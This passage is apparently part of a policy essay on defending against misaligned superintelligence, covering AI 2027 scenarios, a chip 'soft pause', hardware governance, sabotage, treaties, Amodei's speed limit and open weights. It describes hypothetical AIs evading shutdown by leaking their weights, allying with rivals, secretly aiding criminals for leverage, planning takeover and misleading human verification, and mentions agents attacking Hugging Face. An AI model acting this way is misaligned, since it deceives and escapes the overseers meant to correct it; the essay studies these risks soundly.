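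rival's lag + deployment time < attacker's preparation time

The figures in the table are illustrative, in months.

| Case | Lag | Deployment | Total | Attacker's preparation | Does the defence hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | Yes, with 6 months to spare |
| Sabotage doubles deployment time | 6 | 24 | 30 | 24 | No, 6 months late |
| The attack takes half as long to prepare | 6 | 12 | 18 | 12 | No, 6 months late |
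| All physical work takes twice as long | 6 | 24 | 30 | 48 | Yes, with 18 months to spare |
| All physical work takes half as long | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 | No, both sides finish together |
| The attack is fast, but two thirds of the defences already exist | 6 | 4 | 10 | 12 | Yes, with 2 months to spare |

Davidson is right that slow physical work helps defenders. It delays both sides without increasing the lag between them, so the lag matters less. When factories and laboratories work faster, the same six-month lag can decide the outcome, as Kokotajlo fears.

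In the scenario itself, the attacker takes about 30 months and OpenBrain's competitors start three to nine months behind. A friendly rival nine months behind would have 21 months to install defences. Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) discusses how quickly superintelligence could reorganise industry, using the example of Ford's Willow Run factory, which was producing a bomber an hour three years after the American government requested it during the Second World War. The scenario assumes that superintelligence could manage a similar change in one year, but Alexander is sceptical. If defences took three years, they would arrive too late for an attack in mid-2030 even if the rival had no lag. But the attacker would face similar delays, because it needs robots and factories to keep its computers running once people are gone.

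The model leaves out the quality of the defences. In the scenario, OpenBrain's AIs make a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week in September 2027. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal 26 years of ordinary research, although progress is expected to run into limits before then. A rival that far behind might install its defences on time and find that the attacker already knew how to defeat them.

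The attacker can also choose when to act. Consensus-1 waits because waiting is safe and makes success more likely. If it saw people installing effective defences, it might attack earlier, with fewer robots and a worse plan. People would have a better chance against that attack, but less time to prepare for it.

The last row of the table is the best case for defensive acceleration, because whatever defences people install before superintelligence arrives reduce the work left afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people will install much in advance. Before reading Buterin's essay, he asked those who expect defensive AI to stay ahead why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, the delusions that some users develop while talking to chatbots. He added that even after Covid, governments did not shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone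 invest massively in defences.

His complaint fits much of the record on vaccines and indoor air. Project Glasswing is a partial exception because it gave defenders a head start, but Anthropic could see the danger in its own product, and repairs have still lagged. These defences depend on someone recognising the threat early and many other people then doing the work.

### Several superintelligences

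Finnveden expects that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why they would prefer to make deals with one another rather than with humans. A single AI could betray the others to people in return for a reward, and people could use legal institutions to make their offer credible. The AIs would be lying and breaking the law to seize power, so each would have reason to doubt the others' promises. Another commenter suggested that one of three misaligned AIs might do better by helping humans defeat the other two, because it could demand 80% of all future resources instead of settling for a third.

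Thane Ruthenis, another participant, objected that people could not enforce such a deal or check whether a superintelligence would keep it. If the AI gave them tools for checking, it would design the tools to mislead them. Finnveden favours trying to make deals, but thinks people probably wouldn't offer enough even if a generous offer would prevent a takeover. Davidson answered that a small group could make the offer, and that an AI with modest wants might accept a small one. Such deals look most promising with early systems, which people could still understand and punish for cheating.

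*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, explores a world with closer rivals. Three American companies start 2027 about a month apart in AI development, and one of them develops an aligned AI, Elara-3. Agent-4 expects its owners to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy and allies with China's leading AI. It later publishes its own weights and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen countries start using it, and some put it in charge of drone and missile targeting.

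The misaligned AIs estimate they have only a 10% chance of taking over. Waiting would worsen their position, because Elara-3 has far more computing power and is improving quickly. They therefore negotiate. Humans and Elara-3 keep the Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe, and the two misaligned AIs get the other three quarters.

By Bostrom's definition, this might still be an existential catastrophe, because humanity permanently loses most of what it could have had. Many people would still call it a victory, since everyone on Earth survives and few of them had planned to use distant galaxies. The outcome also depends on alignment being slightly easier than in the original scenario and the American government being somewhat more competent. Kokotajlo said the course of events felt a bit too fast and too optimistic.

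The new scenario also describes each side's advantages. An aligned AI can tell the truth about itself and get computing power and other help from people who believe it. A misaligned AI can break laws without asking permission and concentrate on whichever field makes attack easiest. Agent-4, for example, secretly helps criminals so that frightened governments will ask it for protection. Defensive acceleration could make this strategy less effective by leaving fewer fields in which attack is easy. But a misaligned AI might need a weakness in only one vital field, such as protection against engineered germs.

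### The conditions for defence

For Buterin's strategy to work against a hostile superintelligence, four conditions would probably have to hold:

- several developers stay close to the lead
- at least one of them has an aligned AI
- the transition to superintelligence is slow enough for others to respond
- people have defensive tools that they can trust

The first condition looks better in December 2026 than it did in the original scenario, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have leading models. But companies also have stronger unreleased models, so outsiders can't measure the gap between their best models. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the lead while AI was rapidly improving itself. He expects the leaders to buy their competitors, merge with them or drive them out of business instead.

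Open-weight models could provide another check on the leader. Alexander thought they would be too weak, because they were a year or two behind and AI might go from human level to superintelligence in that time or less. The best open-weight models are now only months behind. Buterin argued that opposing open models becomes riskier if safety depends on several groups keeping up with the leader, and Kokotajlo agreed.

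More developers would help only if they did not all make the same mistake. Suppose three companies each have an even chance of producing an aligned AI. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. If they succeed or fail together, it is still 50%. Demski thinks the second case may be closer to the truth, because companies train their models with similar methods and data. Leonard Dung treats each new developer as another chance of disaster. Whether extra developers improve safety therefore depends on whether one aligned AI could protect people from several hostile ones.

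Making an AI safe could also put its developer behind competitors. Kokotajlo expects aligning advanced AI to delay a company by more than three months. A company that was already three months behind and spent another six on alignment would be nine months behind. The company most likely to have a trustworthy AI might therefore be the least able to protect people with it.

A sudden discovery could leave every rival behind. In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin described the worst case as a leap, such as nanotechnology or a hundredfold increase in computing power, that whoever made it could use to find every further improvement first. His 2025 essay therefore supports slowing superintelligence down, and argues that defence is more likely to work the later superintelligence arrives. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains the *AI 2027* team's later proposal that the United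 States and China slow AI and monitor it together.

A defence is hardest to trust when it is itself an advanced AI. Alexander notes that a lie detector for AI would make alignment much easier, but asks whether people should trust the AIs that invented and tested it. Simpler defences are easier to check. An engineer can test an air filter with a particle counter, and a small, well-understood program can check a mathematical proof about software. Ruthenis thinks a superintelligence would find errors in such programs or mislead people about what a proof meant. This risk is a good reason to build and test the tools before superintelligence exists.

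The personal AI that Buterin wants for resisting manipulation is much harder to check than a filter. Kokotajlo points out that in the scenario nobody learns in time how to make AI loyal to anyone. If developers can't align the leading models, they may not be able to align a slightly weaker model meant to protect its owner from them.

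## How could dangerous AI be slowed, and who should be trusted with it?

In January 2025 Buterin proposed two ways to gain time in case superintelligence arrived before the defences were ready. He would make people legally liable for harm done by AI and, if that was not enough, switch off most of the world's AI chips for a year or two. Others propose sabotage, a treaty or a legal speed limit. Each plan gives somebody the power to stop AI, so it matters who that is and what happens when others disobey.

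### Who should pay for the damage?

Buterin wanted rules that would not quickly go out of date. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test these models for safety and made them liable if they took too little care. Buterin rejected the common complaint that the bill threatened open-source AI, but he thought it relied too heavily on training costs. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million, and developers began to spend more of their money on running models rather than training them.

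Liability avoids this problem because it depends on the damage, whatever kind of AI caused it. A victim might sue the user, the company that offers the model as a service (the deployer), or the developer who built it. Buterin prefers user liability because users decide what the AI does. People who might have to pay for an AI's actions would prefer one that keeps checking what they want over one that acts alone for days. User liability also gives companies less reason to keep their models secret or spy on their customers.

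Liability would do little to deter many users because they could not pay for the damage. Suppose a careless way of using AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage, an expected cost of $100,000. A user with $50,000 can't lose more than that, so the user's expected loss is $5, and even a $10 precaution looks like a waste of money. A deployer worth $10 billion faces the full $100,000 and would pay for much better precautions. Buterin replies that most of an AI company's income comes from customers with enough money to be worth suing, and they will demand safe products. He accepts that this is only a partial answer and that deployers and developers should also be liable.

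Liability is harder to apply to developers of open-weight models, because they cannot control what others do with a published model. Buterin suggests treating liability as a tax on control. People could build things they don't control, or they could keep control but would have to use part of it for public purposes such as preventing harm. This is fair to volunteers who publish small programs, but it could also reward a company for publishing a dangerous model to escape responsibility.

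He also suggests making people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it in a catastrophe. Every owner of a data centre or laboratory would then have a reason to secure it. The rule would be hard on hospitals, which already struggle to install security fixes, and on volunteer programmers, who struggle to write them. It would work better if it applied first to large companies that can afford the fixes and the insurance.

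Liability has two limits, no matter who is made liable. First, governments usually exempt their own armed forces and close contractors from safety rules, and Buterin thinks armed forces are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence. Second, courts award damages only after the harm. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and a company that expects to go bankrupt after a $100 billion disaster has no further financial reason to avoid a $10 trillion one.

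Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants liability as well as regulation. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that a company that obeys AI safety laws should still be liable if it fails to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees, and adds that liability alone would not give companies the right incentives.

### A switch for the world's AI chips

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to impose a "soft pause", cutting the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years when AI was becoming dangerous. He thinks one year of work with wartime urgency could easily achieve as much as a hundred complacent years.

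In the most advanced version, manufacturers would add a small security chip to industrial AI hardware, but not to laptops or phones. The hardware would run only if it received three digital signatures each week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The same signatures would unlock every device, so nobody could authorise one data centre without authorising all of them. Buterin suggests that the hardware could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, where anyone could see them.

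A pause would greatly slow training. If every project lost the same share of its computing power, a three-month training run would take two and a half years after a 90% cut and 25 years after a 99% cut. A pause would do less to limit models that already exist. If the world's chips could run 100 million copies of a dangerous model, 1% of those chips could still run a million.

The switch also has to be in place long before anyone needs it, because chips already in use do not contain it. Suppose the world's total computing power doubles every year, every new industrial chip has the lock, and nobody retires the old ones. After one year, half of all computing power would still be unlocked. A shutdown could cut the total by 90% after about three years and four months, and by 99% after nearly seven years. If superintelligence arrived five years after the first locked chips went on sale, the switch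 would be only partly effective.

Requiring all three signatures makes permission hard to forge. If an attacker had an independent 20% chance of stealing each body's key, the chance of getting all three would be less than 1%. But it also lets any one body stop the world's AI. If each body had a 1% chance of failing to sign in a given week, because of a technical fault or a quarrel, the chance of an accidental shutdown within a year would be about 79%. Accepting any two signatures would lower this to about 1.5%, but two bodies would then have to agree to stop a dangerous AI.

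A government that controlled one of the bodies could threaten a shutdown to win an unrelated dispute. This threat would become more effective as hospitals, banks and power companies relied more on AI. A real shutdown would also stop the AI that defenders use to find software flaws and design vaccines. Buterin says the ability to pause would do developers little harm until someone used it, but this was more convincing when few essential services depended on AI.

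Cheating also becomes more valuable as the pause becomes stricter. If one country secretly had 2% of the world's computing power on chips without locks, a 90% cut in everyone else's would leave it with about 17% of what was still running. After a 99% cut, it would have 67% and could be the only country able to train an advanced model. Buterin would rely on random inspections, and thinks armies would find it harder to get an exemption from a hardware lock than from a law. But an army could order chips without the lock, so inspectors would also have to watch the factories. This is easier because few companies can make the most advanced chips.

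Buterin describes both liability and the pause as "temporary stopgaps", because something that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. People would have to use the time gained to build lasting defences. He wants the same limits for everyone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then more or less force China to accept limits. Buterin thinks this approach could combine the dangers of a race with those of concentrated power.

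### Chips that can prove how people use them

Engineers have proposed more selective controls than a worldwide switch. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Kulp and colleagues at RAND examined chips that stop working unless their owner renews a licence, much as Buterin's would, and chips that can exchange data at high speed only within a fixed group. A company could use such a group for ordinary work but could not combine thousands of them to train a leading model.

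*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor that checks how the chip is used. The second processor could certify that a training run stayed below an agreed size, or block a run that exceeded it, without revealing the model or the data. This could matter a great deal for an agreement between the United States and China, because neither would let the other's inspectors read its most valuable secrets. The design would be open source so that each side could check it for hidden controls.

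Selective controls would let hospitals keep working while a dangerous training run was stopped. They would also let whoever writes the rules exempt an army or punish a political opponent, which Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures are meant to prevent. The choice between the two approaches depends on whether one fears the economic damage of a general pause more than favouritism in a selective one.

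Both designs are hard to secure because they have to withstand an owner who has the chip, good equipment and unlimited time. In 2018 researchers extracted the secret keys from SGX, a protected area in Intel's processors, although Intel had designed it to resist the computer's owner. Tampering with one chip would not matter much, but a government that learned how to unlock one could unlock a hundred thousand. A secure case would therefore work best with inspections, which could reveal that large numbers of chips had been opened or had disappeared.

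### Sabotage or a treaty

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang would rely on fear of sabotage to slow dangerous AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a state about to gain superintelligence would threaten every other state, because it might use the system to dominate them or might lose control of it. Its rivals would have good reason to stop the project first. They could start by spying, then hack the project to spoil a training run, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think this situation already exists, and that governments should make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and building data centres far from cities.

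The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after a visible attack, while a saboteur has to act before anything has happened, on uncertain evidence about somebody else's research. Earlier attempts to stop weapons programmes by sabotage or bombing had mixed results. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and Iraq then expanded its nuclear work in secret. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged about a thousand of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. Such delays would help if people used them to make AI safe. But sabotage could start a war, and it would give power to the few states that can hack or bomb one another's data centres. If those states all believed their own AI was under control, deterrence might not slow any of them.

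MIRI's researchers would prefer an international agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth very roughly half a million dollars at the time, would have to keep that hardware where inspectors could monitor it.

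The limit is so low because a group that hid 160 H100s could reach the banned level in six months, assuming each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. With 16, it would take about five years. Better training methods would shorten these times, so the treaty would also ban research that makes superintelligence easier to build. This ban would make the treaty much more intrusive than one on missiles, because officials would have to decide which ideas people may study. Countries that broke the rules or refused to join could face sanctions and, in the end, sabotage or military force.

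Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for this. Critics also doubt that Alexander's preferred Plan A, in which the United States and China slow AI and monitor it together, would happen. Mowshowitz's list of common criticisms in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* starts with the claims that America would never do it and that China wouldn't either. Both claims may be right for now. Washington and Beijing did agree in September 2026 to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, as Amodei (2026) mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but that is a much smaller step than inspections of data centres would be.

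### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei wants to slow AI without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that he had become more worried because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

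Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if people used it for alignment work.

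His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each AI company with roughly the same access as an employee. The companies and governments of democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, they would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

In November he outlined a law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its contents:

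- companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training an advanced model or start using one internally, and would report serious incidents
- government agencies or licensed testers would examine every such model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release
- evaluators would work inside every leading company
- a speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement
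- a further rule would moderate the pace of progress across the industry

The speed limit might be a waiting period, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. If each model took 90 days to develop, a company without a wait could go through about four generations a year, each helping to build the next. A 14-day wait would reduce this only slightly, to 3.5. But if AI cut development to ten days, there would be 36 generations a year without a wait, 15 with a 14-day wait and fewer than four with a 90-day wait. The wait therefore has the most effect during runaway self-improvement, when people would most need it. It does not limit the size of each improvement, so the rule on the industry's overall pace would still be necessary.

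Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure on AI companies to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. The company also postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January, and used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. In the same month, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

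Amodei warns against relying on voluntary action, because one company that refused to take part could endanger everyone. A law would bind American companies. For China, he proposes restricting exports of chips and chip-making equipment, blocking its use of foreign data centres, and protecting models better against theft. He rejects a complete stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This aim makes cooperation harder, since China is unlikely to trust a safety plan designed to keep it behind.

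The table compares the plans.

| Plan | Who holds the power? | What happens if someone defects? | Where is it weakest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft pause | Three international bodies | Locked chips stop working, but hidden unlocked ones keep running | It takes years to install |
| Sabotage | States that can attack data centres | Rivals hack or bomb the project | Attacks could start a war, and secret projects might escape them |
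| MIRI's treaty | A coalition led by the United States and China | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | Neither government is close to agreeing |
| Amodei's speed limit | Democratic governments, with outside evaluators | Regulators block a domestic company, and export controls slow a foreign one | Foreign rivals can keep racing |

All four depend on large numbers of advanced chips that are scarce and hard to hide. As better methods let people do more with fewer chips, all four become less effective.

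### Can an AI company write its own speed limit?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive companies to take risks. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A rule that slowed every company could protect the company in front. Karpf would take Amodei's warnings only seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power.

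In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rejects the broader suspicion that companies invented the danger to win favourable rules. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. He adds that the heads of the AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that they are sincere, but sincere people can still write rules that suit their own companies, so Karpf's question about who should set the pace remains.

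Amodei's proposal partly answers it by giving the government the final decision. He wants a well-defined procedure for blocking models, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. It is unclear whether Congress will pass anything like this. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised to regulate AI, but the political scientist Steven Cohen told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

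### Alexander's fallback

If no pause or speed limit comes in time, somebody will probably build superintelligence in a race. Safety researchers disagree about whether the more careful companies should try to be first. *Against SURA*, an essay by Alexander that started a long argument in November 2026, defended staying in the race as a fallback. It opposed the view he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). According to SURA, companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if others carry on, their employees should resign, and a country that understands the danger should restrict AI even if China does not.

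Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises Alexander's reasons for opposing SURA. Alexander still prefers a global pause such as Plan A, but he thinks it probably won't happen, and that many of the futures in which humanity survives will come from Plan C, his name for doing without a pause. He therefore thinks people should work for a pause while preparing for its failure. A pause needs public concern, informed politicians and ways to verify compliance, whereas Plan C needs AI companies whose leaders and staff care about alignment. SURA would remove those people from the race.

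Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a pause, and humanity has a 90% chance of surviving if there is one. Without a pause, its chance is 50% if careful companies lead the race and 30% if they have quit. Humanity's overall chance of surviving is then 58% if the careful companies stay and 42% if they quit, unless quitting makes a pause more likely. Quitting would have to raise the chance of a pause from 20% to about 47% to match the 58% chance from staying.

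The answer changes if alignment in a race is nearly hopeless. Suppose humanity's chance of survival without a pause is 5% with careful companies in front and 3% without them. Quitting is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of a pause from 20% to just 22%. This is why people who agree with MIRI about alignment tend to favour stopping, while Alexander does not.

Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only on some combination of these assumptions: alignment is close to hopeless without a pause, racing is wrong whatever its consequences, racing uses up valuable time, and resignations help to bring about a pause. He also thinks SURA would make a pause less likely.

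Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's strongest point is that a pause is unlikely, but he disagrees with much of the rest. He thinks that people who leave the leading companies and publicly raise the alarm clearly do some good, and that moderate forms of SURA would probably help even under Plan C. For example, a resignation can worry politicians and make the managers who remain more careful.

Companies also have options between racing and quitting for good. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company stop its work on more capable models, move the staff to alignment and products, and invite others to join. If nobody did, it could resume training, having lost some of its lead but kept its researchers. Irving admits that it is difficult to get companies to promise such conditional pauses, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their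 rivals' actions. Anthropic took a small step in this direction when it postponed its next model, though Amodei did not make the postponement depend on anyone else's response.

### Buterin's reply

Buterin answered on 28 November in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), with what he called medium confidence. In Plan C, as he describes it, the safety-minded companies race to widen their lead, then pause together when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent. They put all their effort into making one system safe and release it at the last possible moment before less careful companies catch up. Buterin accepts that this makes sense to the people inside those companies. But he argues that it amounts to the same thing as the cruder nationalism of some technology entrepreneurs, because both groups conclude that they are the good side and must therefore get powerful AI first.

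Buterin's main argument draws on one of Alexander's own essays from the 2010s, which called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence is symmetric because it works equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks racing for superintelligence is also symmetric, since a Chinese company, the Pentagon and OpenAI could each decide that its own values were the safest and speed up for the same reason as Anthropic. He asks people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He adds that in many conflicts both sides have good reason to think they are right, and each can ruin the world by trying to win outright.

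Defensive acceleration follows the same principle, because it does not rely on good people being in charge. A superintelligence might endanger others if an enemy had it, but an air filter in an enemy's school would not.

Alexander replied that he too prefers bargains in which everyone gains. His first choice is still a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, as Pace (2026) quotes him in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. He accepts that these companies might fail to agree. The remaining dispute is about what people should do if every bargain fails. Buterin's principle is least helpful in that case, because refusing to race does not stop anyone who rejects the principle. But it explains why bargains fail, since each company that prepares to win gives the others a reason to do the same.

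Plan C also depends on the careful companies having a long enough lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), a writer using the name CA23 describes Anthropic as following much the same plan and estimates that its lead will give it less than a month to work on alignment. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so Plan C might provide less than a tenth of the time he considers valuable. This gives even people who don't object to racing a good practical reason to put more effort into a pause.

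Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread between companies. He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a safety measure to tell the companies they turned down, which then often take an interest in it. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that rivals copy the speed along with the safety measures, and that even Anthropic's measures are far from adequate.

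### Should powerful models be open to everyone?

Publishing a model's weights gives power to everyone with the hardware to run it, so it is the most direct alternative to trusting a few companies. In 2024, according to CryptoSlate, Buterin called open models that run on ordinary computers a hedge against a future in which a few central servers mediate most human thought. He also supported stricter rules for large models than for small ones. In his reply to Alexander, he sympathizes with open-weight developers in China and elsewhere, and objects to calling them "distillation attackers" for training their models on the outputs of American ones.

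Many companies agree with him about openness. In July 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred others signed a letter supporting it, and OpenAI later joined them. They argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because a closed model can also be stolen, be misused or fail in ways outsiders can't see.

The case against open weights starts from the fact that nobody can take them back. A company can correct a closed model, monitor it for criminal use or switch it off. Once it has published the weights, anyone can copy them and train away the safeguards. A soft pause could limit the number of chips that run such a model, but could not remove the copies. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), Alexander wrote that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. He concluded that aligning such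 models cannot permanently prevent human misuse or loss of control.

Even so, Alexander does not want to ban open models yet. The best ones have been about six months behind the best closed models for several years. If the closed models were aligned, their developers would have those six months to warn people and prepare. He also thinks governments dislike acting before a disaster but react strongly after a small one. If criminals used open models for hacking that cost billions of dollars, politicians would ban the models long before civilisation was in danger. A superintelligence planning a takeover would avoid giving such a warning, so Alexander would save his political influence for that threat.

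He applies the same reasoning to biological attacks. Most terrorists who have tried them were very bad at it, and the median number of deaths in the attacks he looked up was zero. AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and he expects even two deaths from an AI-assisted attack to cause a panic.

Alexander's argument is weaker for biological attacks than for hacking, as he partly acknowledges, because biological attacks are rare. If there were one serious attempt every two years on average, and AI went from doubling an attacker's ability to multiplying it a thousandfold in six months, there would be roughly a 78% chance of no attempt during those six months. The first attack to alert governments could then be catastrophic. Alexander thinks AI would also make attempts more frequent, and that hacking alone would be enough to get governments'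 attention. But a ban at that point would come too late to stop people from using models they had already downloaded.

Buterin's support for open models therefore depends partly on the defences he proposes. Publishing a model that can design a pandemic would be much less dangerous if the world had clean indoor air and fast vaccines. A developer could test a model for such abilities before release and delay publishing the weights if it had them. Anthropic has taken roughly this position by supporting open-weight models without dangerous capabilities, although someone still has to decide which capabilities are dangerous.
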